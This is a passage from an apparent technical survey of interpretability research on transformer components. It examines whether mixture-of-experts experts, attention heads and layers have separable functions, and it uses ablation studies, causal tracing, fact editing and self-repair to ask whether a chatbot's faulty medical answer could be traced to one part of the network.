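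Herbst and colleagues also tested whether an expert's label could be used to predict its effect on the output. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, they generated 20 test sentences from the label alone. In a sentence containing "the elephant in the room", for instance, the expert should become active at the "the" before "room" and make "room" more likely. They then estimated how much each expert in the layer directly raised the score of the target word. In most cases, the expert being tested ranked first or at least in the top eight.

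The top-eight result is weaker than it sounds, because only eight experts per layer are active on a token in OLMoE, so any chosen expert that raises the word's score at all is in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left out the labelled expert about 80% of the time, but even routing would leave out any given expert 87.5% of the time. On matching sentences, the router consistently chose the labelled expert, and this contrast is the useful evidence that the labels help predict when an expert will be active. It is less clear whether the output depends on the expert, because the experiment did not switch any expert off. Herbst and colleagues recommend ablations before anyone relies on a label.

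### The expert that closes brackets

Herbst and colleagues conclude from the labels that experts are narrow task specialists. An expert may work mainly within one subject, but it performs a particular operation there. Their clearest example, whose label scored a perfect 1.0, is expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE. It makes closing braces more likely inside LaTeX formulas, where every opening brace needs a closing one.

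They also looked for specialisation without relying on labels. They sorted the model's vocabulary into clusters of related tokens and compared two distributions over the clusters: $P$, for one expert, and $Q$, the average for its layer. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$S = \tfrac12\sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac12\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

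which is 0 if the expert matches its layer and 1 if the two have no cluster in common. If half of the tokens that an expert promotes were brackets, against a tenth for its layer, and brackets and everything else were the only two clusters, the score would be 0.15. Herbst and colleagues computed it once for the tokens an expert receives and once for the tokens it promotes. With 5,000 clusters, three of the OLMoE experts they studied closely scored as follows.

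| Expert | Apparent job | Tokens received | Tokens promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | Closing LaTeX braces | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | Completing the jargon of role-playing games | 0.102 | 0.417 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Recognising fragments of spelling in names | 0.176 | 0.130 |

The game expert mostly receives common words such as "and" and "of", but in the right context it promotes words like "raid" and "dungeon". Someone who looked only at the routing log would probably miss this.

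Herbst and colleagues also point out that scores in the late layers are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, and infer that the experts are narrowly specialized. This is weaker evidence than the difference between input and output at the same number of clusters, because dividing the vocabulary more finely tends to raise the divergence for any expert.

Features from sparse autoencoders provide some support for fine-grained specialisation. According to *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), more than half of about a million features in each layer have a single dominant expert. An investigator who knows which feature went wrong could therefore often identify its dominant expert. Knowing the expert would narrow down the faulty feature much less, because if a layer has around a hundred experts, each dominates thousands of features on average.

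### Neurons that cross expert boundaries

Zhou and colleagues did not assume that the expert was the right unit. They scored every neuron by how much it contributes to the hidden state over a set of documents:

$$I = \lVert w\rVert\,\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t\,a_t)^2}$$

Here $a_t$ is the neuron's activity on token $t$, $p_t$ is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert (zero if the router does not choose that expert), and $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of the vector through which the neuron changes the hidden state. If two neurons have equally long vectors, one with activity 3 in an expert with weight 0.2 contributes slightly less than one with activity 1 in an expert with weight 0.7, because the products of activity and weight are 0.6 and 0.7.

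In six models, researchers identified the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that were most important for each of nine kinds of text: chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as free text and as multiple-choice questions, plus computer code. Two separate samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74% of their important neurons. Different kinds of text shared 15 to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

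Differences in vocabulary could have produced this result, but the gap between same-kind and different-kind overlap kept 74 to 91% of its size when the comparison was limited to the few tokens that appear in every kind of text. The model therefore uses different neurons for even a very common token in a medical text than in a program.

They then asked where these neurons are. For each kind of text, they took the neurons that were important for that kind alone and compared every expert with its layer:

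$$F = \frac{x/s}{m/S}$$

For medicine, $x$ is the number of medicine-only neurons in the expert, and $s$ is the number of its neurons that are exclusive to any one kind of text. $m$ and $S$ are the corresponding counts for the layer. If 30 of an expert's 100 exclusive neurons are medicine-only, compared with 10% of the layer's exclusive neurons, then $F = 3$.

On average, the experts with a statistically clear excess for a given kind of text made up 13 to 23% of all experts, depending on the model, but held 66 to 83% of the neurons exclusive to that kind. In OLMoE, these experts were 17% of the total. They received 30% of the router's selections on their own kind of text and 17% on other kinds, the same share they would get if the router chose evenly among all experts. This is why counting medical tokens can identify experts that receive more than their share, but searching for an expert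 that handles only medicine fails.

Which neurons are important depends on the form of the task as well as its subject. In five of the six models, free-text medical writing and multiple-choice medical questions shared only 41 to 52% of their important neurons. A list of the neurons important for a model's exam answers would therefore miss about half of those important for the medical advice it gives in a chat.

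Unlike Herbst and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues switched off parts of the models they studied. When they set the top 10% of neurons for code to zero, all six models' scores on two programming tests fell from between 29% and 98% to 0.4% or less. Removing a random 10% of neurons lowered scores by at most 16 points on any test.

The results were less consistent for medicine. Removing medical neurons lowered the score on a set of medical questions in five models but raised it in the sixth, from 15% to as much as 46%. That model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and afterwards it mostly answered "yes" or "no". Its score rose because those are more often the correct answers, not because it had become better at medicine.

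These ablations show that a model needs the neurons, but not that repairing its performance on one subject would leave its performance on others intact. Each set includes neurons that other kinds of text also use. Zhou and colleagues tested each altered model only on tasks that matched the neurons they had removed, so the model without its code neurons may have lost some of its medical ability too.

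### Experts in models that handle images

With images, researchers can compare more directly what a router sends to an expert and what the expert responds to. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) trained small image networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts, then bypassed the router and passed every image through every expert. On a much broader collection of images, covering 1,854 kinds of object, one expert that had seemed to specialise in deer responded most strongly to grainy textures, which the deer photographs had in common.

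They also had 66 descriptions of each object, such as "animal-related" or "metallic", derived from people's judgements of similarity. In a four-expert network, these explained 42 to 54% of the variation in the router's scores but only 13 to 20% of the variation in how strongly the experts responded. The routing was easier to describe in human terms than the computation, the opposite of what was found for the LaTeX expert. The networks were small, and the experts had to process images that the router would never have sent them, so the comparison with language models is loose. But the results do show that an expert's function can seem obvious from one set of examples and turn out to be something else on another.

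Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, came closer to testing a repair. For each expert in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which takes both images and text, they found the ten words that best matched the expert's row in the router. They counted an expert as medical if at least nine of the ten words related to medicine. The model had no single medical expert, since 1,103 experts met this threshold.

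They then trained the medical experts on medical questions. When they trained only those experts, the model's accuracy on such questions was 49.4%. It rose to 50.7% when they also trained the router, and to 54.1% when they added the attention layers' input weights and the final output layer. Training the router made much more difference in mathematics, where it raised accuracy from 52.2% to 63.4%. Choosing the right experts helped in medicine, where an equal number picked at random from the remaining experts did worse, but it made little difference in mathematics. The best results required changes to parts that every subject shares, which counts against the idea that experts can be repaired independently.

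### Which errors could an investigator assign to an expert?

If Herbst and colleagues are right about an expert's job, an investigator could assign some errors to that expert. Suppose OLMoE leaves a brace open in a formula. Expert 17 in layer 15 has a known job that matches the error, so the investigator could check whether the router chose it and whether the expert's output raised the score of the closing brace. The investigator would then need an ablation to find out whether the expert was at fault or another part had overridden it.

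How many experts have a job as clear as that? Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, inspected all 8,192 experts in a small language model of their own design. Each of these experts is about as simple as an expert can be. It measures the hidden state along one direction and adds an amount of one other direction to it, so it is really a single neuron. They listed the ten words that each expert promoted most and sorted the experts by hand:

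- About 15% were clear specialists, whose ten words all belonged to one category, such as numbers or European capitals.
- About 8% turned one kind of thing into another, for example verb stems into endings.
- About 12% collected very common tokens and stray symbols.
- The remaining 65% were moderately polysemantic.

An expert with only one output direction can still promote several unrelated kinds of word. Ternovtsii and Bilak describe experts of this type as monosemantic by construction, but their own count contradicts that description.

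For some of the clear specialists, their results would satisfy the third condition fairly well, at least on the prompts they tried. Blocking an expert for place names made place names 23% less likely on relevant prompts, while blocking a random expert had no effect. Rewriting the place-name expert's output made place names 46% less likely and changed nothing on unrelated prompts. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose those experts for the test prompts.

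The 15% is the most relevant figure available, and it rises to 23% if experts that perform a definite conversion are included. It may not hold for large models. An OLMoE expert contains 1,024 neurons and processes about an eighth of all tokens, so it has many more chances to do unrelated things, although a large model also has more room to separate different jobs. The label scores from Herbst and colleagues suggest a much higher share, but only for the moments when an expert is most active. On present evidence, it seems safer to assume that a minority of experts have one clear job, and that even these can be at fault only for errors that match that job.

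The bad medical answer is probably not that sort of error. To get it right, the model has to recognise two drugs, recall that they interact and give that fact more weight than a reassuring reply, and no expert in these studies does anything like all of this. The method of Zhou and colleagues could identify the neurons that matter most for medical text. But most of the neurons on that list alone would be in roughly a sixth of the experts in every layer, among neurons that the model uses for other subjects.

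## Attention heads that do several jobs

To answer the question about the two medicines, the model had to relate the drug names to each other, which is a function of its attention heads. Some heads have more clearly described functions than most experts do. Researchers have named families of heads after a single operation, so heads are promising candidates for meeting the first condition, a statable function.

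A head draws on other tokens in varying amounts and turns what it finds there into an update:

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,W h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$ (the shares add up to 1), $W$ is a grid of numbers belonging to the head, and $o_i$ is the update. A description of a head's job can cover which tokens it attends to, what update it produces, or both.

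### Heads with names

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models in which 48 heads read the source sentence. They identified three kinds of job, mostly from where the heads looked:

- A positional head gives its largest share of attention to the same neighbour, either the token before or the token after, at least 90% of the time.
- A syntactic head links words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject, clearly more often than a rule that always guesses the most common distance between them.
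- A rare-word head, in the first layer, points to the least common words in the sentence.

In a model trained on film subtitles, the best syntactic head found a verb's subject 77% of the time, compared with 45% for the rule. For matching adjectives to their nouns, the best head scored 81% and the rule 80%, so the model may have had no head specialized for that relation.

Voita and colleagues then gradually pruned the heads while continuing to train the remaining ones. In an English-to-Russian model, they could remove 38 of the 48 heads and lose only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The full model scored about 30. The heads with recognisable jobs generally survived longest. But when few heads were left, some jobs moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track grammar as well. A head's job in these models therefore depended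 partly on how many other heads remained.

A successor head has a more precise job, which is to turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday", "first" into "second" or "A" into "B". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) collected eight kinds of sequence and checked what each head writes when it reads one item. A head qualifies if, for more than half of the items, it scores the correct next item above every other member of the sequence. They found such heads in models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

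In the language model Pythia-1.4B, one head in layer 12 (L12H0) passed this test on about eight times as many items as the next-best head. Gould and colleagues then gave the model 64 passages containing numbered lists, each ending just before the next label. In all 64, removing L12H0's direct contribution lowered the correct label's score more than removing any other head's did. If a chatbot based on this model numbered the steps of a treatment 1, 2 and 4, an investigator would know which head to examine first.

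### The same head on ordinary text

Gould and colleagues then asked the question the other way round. They took 128 passages of ordinary text, replaced L12H0's output with its average, and looked at where the model's predictions got worse. Only 38% of the head's total benefit came from finding the next item in a sequence. The rest came from other behaviour:

- It completed acronyms. After "Microsoft Test Manager (", it promoted "MT".
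- It copied tokens that had already appeared in the passage.
- It promoted items from further along a sequence, such as "third" when it attended to "first".
- About 29% of the benefit fitted none of these descriptions.

The shares depend on the method. When Gould and colleagues replaced the head's output with its output on random passages, rather than its average output, succession accounted for 33% of the benefit, and acronyms, copying and later items for about 10% each. When they also counted effects that reached the answer through later parts of the network, succession's share fell to between 27% and 30%.

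Promoting later items may not be a separate job. The head's weights favour items after the correct one over items before it, so promoting "third" after "first" could be an imprecise form of succession. Acronyms are harder to explain this way, because collecting initials has no obvious connection to counting.

L12H0 is thus the main head for numbered lists, but numbered lists and similar sequences account for well under half of its usefulness, so its name, though accurate for that task, is misleading as a description of the whole head. This matters for the third condition, independent repair, because an engineer who retrained L12H0 to fix a numbering error could also change how the model writes acronyms.

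### Counting jobs in GPT-2 small

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find out how common such heads are by inspecting all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of the 12 heads in each layer. Each feature's direction $d_i$ then consists of 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. Head $k$'s share of feature $i$ is

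$$s_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

If a feature has a slice of length 0.8 in one head, 0.6 in another and 0 in the rest, the first head's share is 0.8 / 1.4, or 57%.

For each head, they read through the ten features in which it had the largest share. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related, so those heads may have a single job. The other 130 had features that seemed unrelated, which led to the estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two things.

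Kissane and colleagues caution that this figure could be wrong in either direction. There may be fewer than 14 single-job heads, because a head with ten related features might have an unrelated eleventh. There may also be more, because ten features that look unrelated may have something in common at a level of abstraction the reader missed, and the autoencoder may have learned some features that mean nothing. The judgements were also subjective, and they covered only what heads write, not what determines where they attend.

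They did check one head without using the autoencoder. The features of head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2) suggested that it copies digits, as in a series of captions reading "Image 2/8" and "Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. They created prompts for each task and switched off the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Switching off head 10.2 had the largest effect on both tasks. This is good evidence that the head does both jobs, at least in comparison with others in its layer, but it covers only one head out of 130.

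The same study shows that a head's name can also be too broad. Induction heads continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, they promote "B". GPT-2 small has two of them in layer 5, which looked redundant. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.5 works after a single repeated token, while head 5.1 mostly works only after two or more. When they altered passages so that only one token still matched, head 5.1's attention to the expected continuation fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5.5's was still 0.43. An investigator who knew only that both were induction heads might examine the wrong one.

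### Do larger models have tidier heads?

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and in a model with more heads, each head could have fewer jobs. Elhelo and Geva (2024) studied six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They used a head's weights to calculate how strongly each word it reads leads it to promote every word in the vocabulary. A head that implements "country to capital", for example, should promote "Paris" when it reads "France". They tested 20 relations in four categories: factual knowledge, language, translation, and simple operations such as copying. They counted a head as implementing a relation if the right word was among the few it promoted most (usually the top 10 or 25) for at least 15% of the relation's word pairs.

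Among heads that implemented at least one relation, the share with relations from more than one category was 38% in GPT-2 xl, 20% in Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and 11% in Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. Elhelo and Geva describe this as a general decrease with size, but the evidence for that is thin, because the share differs only between model families, which also differ in design and vocabulary. They suggest that the way Llama models group heads may explain the low figure for the 8B version.

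These percentages also don't contradict the 90% for GPT-2 small. A head that copied names and completed web addresses would count as having one category here, because web addresses are not among the 20 relations. Elhelo and Geva also examined heads that earlier studies had named and found additional functions in all of them.

Elhelo and Geva also ran ablations. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads for "country to capital" cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero and hardly changed accuracy on other tasks. Removing the same number of random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%. These results come close to meeting the second and third conditions, except that the unit was a group of up to 150 heads. They had also chosen comparison tasks that shared few heads with the task being tested. Even so, removing the heads that turn adjectives into comparatives ("big" into "bigger") lowered accuracy on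 other tasks from 92% to 63%.

Translation gives a more detailed example of what a head's second job might be. To translate the English "it" into German, a model needs the gender of the noun that "it" refers to, which may be in an earlier sentence. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied this and similar ambiguities in four models with up to 9 billion parameters. They forced a head to put 99% of its attention on a chosen word, such as the noun, and checked whether the model then picked the right translation more often.

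In each model, Maka and colleagues found heads they call general-purpose. Forcing these heads to attend to several different relations improved the results, across languages and kinds of ambiguity. They suspect that the updates from such a head have something in common that helps with all of these tasks. If so, the head may have one broad job that researchers have described too narrowly. This is also one of the doubts about the count for GPT-2 small.

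People can mean three things by a head's function. The head may attend to a relation, the model may depend on that attention, or the model may do better with more of it. One of these can be true without the others. One head in EuroLLM 1.7B attended strongly to the ambiguous word in the source sentence, but forcing that attention up or down made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. Other heads probably attend to the same relation, so a head's attention pattern is weak evidence that the answer depended on that head.

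Maka and colleagues also tried a lasting repair, training a single head to attend more to the relevant word. In the best case, accuracy on German pronouns rose by 2.7 percentage points from 83.1%, and BLEU fell by only 0.08. Training one of the general-purpose heads raised accuracy by 2.0 to 2.3 points and lowered BLEU by 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the relation. With so few heads, the difference could be due to chance, though it would be expected if heads with more jobs are harder to change without side effects. BLEU is also a crude measure here, because a single wrong word barely changes it.

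### One job in several heads

Splitting heads into smaller parts might solve the problem of multiple jobs. *Beyond Components* (2025) separates a head's weights into independent directions and reports that different directions within one head have different functions. But a job can also extend beyond a single head, and then no part of that head will contain all of it.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces. They trained the split so that the model needs only a few pieces for any given input. Each piece could span all the heads in a layer. In the attention layer they examined most closely, every piece of the weights that determine where heads attend was spread over more than one head.

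This layer has a head that most researchers would call a previous-token head, because on average most of its attention goes to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues found one piece of the weights that was active on nearly every token and had a large presence in that head, but also in others. When they removed it, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head of the layer that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other piece of the same kind had no visible effect. This suggests that several heads shared the mechanism, which was just most obvious in the previous-token head.

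Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, approached the same problem from the side of the task. They worked with four Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and gave each head a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They then adjusted all the gates together to minimise

$$L(G) = -\sum \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term rewards correct answers $y$ to questions $x$. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}(G_h)$ increases as head $h$'s gate opens, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates open and a negative one pushes them shut. Nam and colleagues ran the procedure with both signs of $\lambda$. If a head's gate stays open when $\lambda$ is negative, the head is helping with the task ("facilitating"). If the gate stays shut when $\lambda$ is positive, the head is interfering. If the gate follows the push in both cases, the head is irrelevant.

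They repeated this ten times for each model and task, with different random starting points. The results for Llama-3.1 8B show how much the answer depended on the run:

| Task | Helps in every run | Helps in at least one run | Interferes in every run | Interferes in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% of heads | 68.5% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% | 0.6% | 22.2% |
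| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% | 1.0% | 21.2% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads, with little overlap, each sufficient for the task. Whether a head helps or interferes depends on which other heads are on. In their review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) make the general point that when a head's effect depends on other heads, its importance is not a property of the head itself.

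Because the results varied between runs, an investigator who searched for the heads responsible for a chatbot's bad answer could get a different list on a second attempt. This is true even of interfering heads, which would be the obvious ones to blame because the model does better without them. Almost none of them interfered in every run. The variation does not mean that a head's role changes at random in normal use, since a chatbot answers with all its heads on.

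Other methods give much shorter lists. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) scored the heads of a Llama 3.1 model of the same size on eight functions, such as recalling knowledge and logical reasoning, and fewer than 7% had an importance above 0.001. The two results need not conflict, because a head that contributes little in the intact model may still become useful once other heads are turned off.

Nam and colleagues also tried to separate two skills, working out a task from examples and following a written instruction. In one test, the model had to turn singular nouns into plurals. With gates chosen to preserve learning from examples, accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to zero. With gates chosen to preserve instruction following instead, accuracy with examples fell to zero, but accuracy with instructions also fell, to 21%. The separation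 was cleaner for some other tasks, such as translating English words into French. Even where the skills can be separated, the method identifies which heads matter but not what they compute.

### When an ablation is evidence

Much of the evidence about heads comes from ablations, which are easier to get wrong than they look. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found an error in existing code meant to switch off one head of GPT-2 small at a time. The model's attention layer places the heads' outputs side by side and then mixes them. The code zeroed a slice of the layer's output after the mixing, when the slice no longer corresponded to a single head.

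Suppose two heads output 3 and 5, and the mixing step computes their sum and difference, giving (8, −2). Setting head 1's output to zero before the mixing gives (5, −5), which is what the layer would produce without head 1. Setting the first number to zero after the mixing gives (0, −2), which keeps head 1's contribution to the difference and removes head 2's contribution to the sum.

Huang compared the two methods on a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated (0.057). None of the five heads that seemed most important under one method were in the top five under the other. An investigator who used the faulty code would have got a definite ranking with no sign in it that it was wrong.

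With the correct method, Huang chose the five most important heads on one half of the examples and tested them on the other half. The ranking of all the heads was nearly identical in the two halves (a correlation of 0.974). Removing one of the five lowered the correct word's log probability by 0.41 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.03 for randomly chosen heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. None of the 1,000 random draws of either kind matched the five.

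Huang used probabilities instead of accuracy because accuracy could miss a head's effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answer. The model got none of a set of simple sums right, so its accuracy on those could not fall.

These results show that the five heads matter for copying, but not that copying is their specific function. When Huang removed the same heads while the model attempted the sums, the probability of the correct answer fell about two thirds as much as it had for copying. The difference might have been chance ($p = 0.078$), and it was smaller in a larger repeat ($p = 0.274$). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, so they may do something basic that most tasks rely on. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the selected heads had a clearly larger effect on copying than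 on sums, so the test can find such a difference.

Huang ranks such claims on a ladder. An effect that beats matched controls is on the third rung, which is enough to say that a head matters for the task. Saying that the task is the head's own requires at least the fourth rung, where the effect must be specific to the task. The fifth rung requires an account of what the head computes. The successor head shows that even a well-supported fifth-rung account can cover only part of what a head does.

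Someone who offers an ablation as evidence of fault should therefore show that it removed only the head, and that removing comparable heads did not have the same effect. This is difficult for a single incident. Huang used 100 examples to choose heads and another 100 to test them, but the investigator of the bad medical answer starts with one. The investigator would have to write many similar questions about medicines, find the heads whose removal makes the false reassurance less likely, and confirm the result on questions not used in the search. The investigator could then use questions on unrelated subjects to check whether the heads' effect is specific to medicines.

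A head that passed all of these tests could still be working normally. A head that moves the drug names to the end of the question, where the model starts its answer, would affect a correct answer as much as the false one. The size of the effect is only a rough guide to the head's contribution, because switching a head off puts the network in a state that did not occur in training, and later layers may partly compensate for the loss. These tests also don't show what the head's output should have been for those two drugs.

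## Layers that compensate for one another

If an investigator switches off a head that carries the drug names, the bad medical answer may hardly change, because later parts of the network compensate for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It threatens the second condition, separable contribution, for every kind of component, and much of the early evidence for it comes from whole layers. Layers are the largest named parts inside a transformer, so if heads and experts are too entangled to judge one at a time, the investigator might still hope to identify the layer where the answer went wrong.

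### What layers do in sequence

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Deleting a middle layer did little harm, and swapping two middle layers did even less.

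To explain this pattern, Lad and colleagues propose that a model works in four stages:

1. Detokenization. The early layers join tokens into whole words and names. Their heads attend mostly to nearby tokens.
2. Feature engineering. The next layers work out what the words mean in context. A simple classifier is best at telling the "bank" of a river from the "bank" that someone robbed when it reads hidden states from the middle layers, although the model has not settled on a next token by then.
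3. Prediction ensembling. From about halfway, many neurons raise the scores of particular tokens, and the range of likely next tokens narrows.
4. Residual sharpening. In the last few layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens come to outnumber those that raise them.

The stages describe bands of layers with loose boundaries. Lad and colleagues say that one layer may take part in several stages and that individual tokens may follow different paths. The later conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, still calls the stages a hypothesis. Only the first layer comes close to having a clear function of its own, which is to convert each token into a form the rest of the network can use.

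An investigator could perhaps trace the bad medical answer to one stage of the network. If the model had confused two drugs with similar names, the investigator would look first at the early layers. Tracing the error to a single layer is harder, because the middle layers overlap so much in what they do that someone who deleted them one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered.

### Locating a fact and changing it

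Causal tracing is a less destructive way to search for the right layer. Researchers damage the input, then restore one part of the network at a time to see which part brings the answer back:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save the output of every layer. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
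3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved values for one token in a few neighbouring layers, and see how far the probability recovers.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$T = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If the restored layers bring the probability back to 0.462, then $T$ is 0.5, and those layers seem to carry a good deal of information about where the Space Needle is.

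ROME, a method for overwriting single facts in a model's weights, edits the layer with the best average tracing results, which is layer 6 in the 28-layer model GPT-J. This choice rests partly on the assumption that a fact should be edited where tracing finds it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, used ROME to replace each with a false one at several different layers, and compared the tracing results with the editing results.

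At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful when the tracing effect was stronger (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. On average, its edits achieved 99% of the largest possible change at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Success varied little within a layer, so tracing had little to explain, and much of the 94.7% may come from the failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, models and datasets. The high success rate also supports their main point, since ROME could overwrite a fact at almost any depth, regardless of where tracing had located it.

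They then designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, in which the edit had to recover the true answer from a noisy input. Tracing results did predict success on this task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

Locating a function and repairing it are therefore separate tasks. A mechanic could correct excessive pressure on a car's rear brakes by fitting a second valve further down the pipe, but this would not show where the fault was. Similarly, an engineer might correct the medical answer by editing layer 6 even though the error arose in layer 18. The edit would also have to work when users phrased the question differently and leave facts about similar drugs unchanged.

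### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) investigated which layers of a language model matter when it recalls a fact. They gave a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways.

A layer's direct effect is what it adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. Researchers measure it by converting only that layer's update into token scores. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers run on the changed input. McGrath and colleagues ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts.

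They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. In most layers, the total effect was smaller. They looked at what the later layers did after an ablation and found two reasons.

The first was that another attention layer contributed more. In their examples, ablating an attention layer such as layer 18 made attention layer 20 add much more to the answer's score, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

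McGrath and colleagues also found that some late feed-forward blocks normally lower the score of the leading answer, an effect they call erasure. When they ablated an attention layer that had been raising that score, these blocks lowered it less.

The two responses were strongest when a middle layer was ablated, together restoring about 70% of the lost score. If a middle layer added 2 points to the score of "baseball", ablating it would remove those 2 points, later layers would add back about 1.4, and the measured drop would be only about 0.6. The amount of compensation was also fairly predictable from the size of the ablated layer's direct effect, which explained 92% of the variation at layer 23. By that depth, almost all of the compensation came from reduced erasure, while the Hydra effect contributed a larger share in earlier layers.

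Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is then the attention layer that has the effect in the intact network or the parts that compensate once that layer is gone. For a past incident, the original layer is the better answer, because the chatbot gave its bad medical answer with every layer running, and the compensation occurs only in the investigator's experiment. For a repair, the compensating parts matter just as much. An engineer who removed the layer that promoted the word "safe" might find that later layers restored most of the word's score.

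Erasure can also make it unclear which layer to fault. Suppose one layer promoted the word "safe" and a late feed-forward block lowered the word's score, but not by enough. An investigator could fault the layer for promoting the word or the block for suppressing it too weakly. No specification settles the question, and such blocks also lower the scores of correct answers.

### How much of it is repair?

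McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers of one model on factual prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text, in models from several families. They defined self-repair as the difference between the change in the correct token's score and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

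Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. The network made up for almost none of the removed head's contribution on some tokens and more than all of it on others, where the model did better without the head. This rules out a simple correction, such as assuming that every ablation shows 30% of a component's real effect.

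Some of the apparent repair is a by-product of arithmetic. Before a transformer turns its final total into token scores, it divides the total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If $S$ is the size before the ablation and $S'$ the size after it, and no other part changes its output, the correct token's score changes by

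$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

Suppose the score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it makes $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$, so the score falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5. More than half of the head's effect seems to have been repaired, although every other component did the same thing as before. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and they treat the figure as a rough guide.

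They also traced erasure to small sets of neurons. If a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both effects, and the score falls by only 0.3. The neuron compensates by no longer subtracting, though an investigator might look for one that started adding. The neurons responsible for erasure differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

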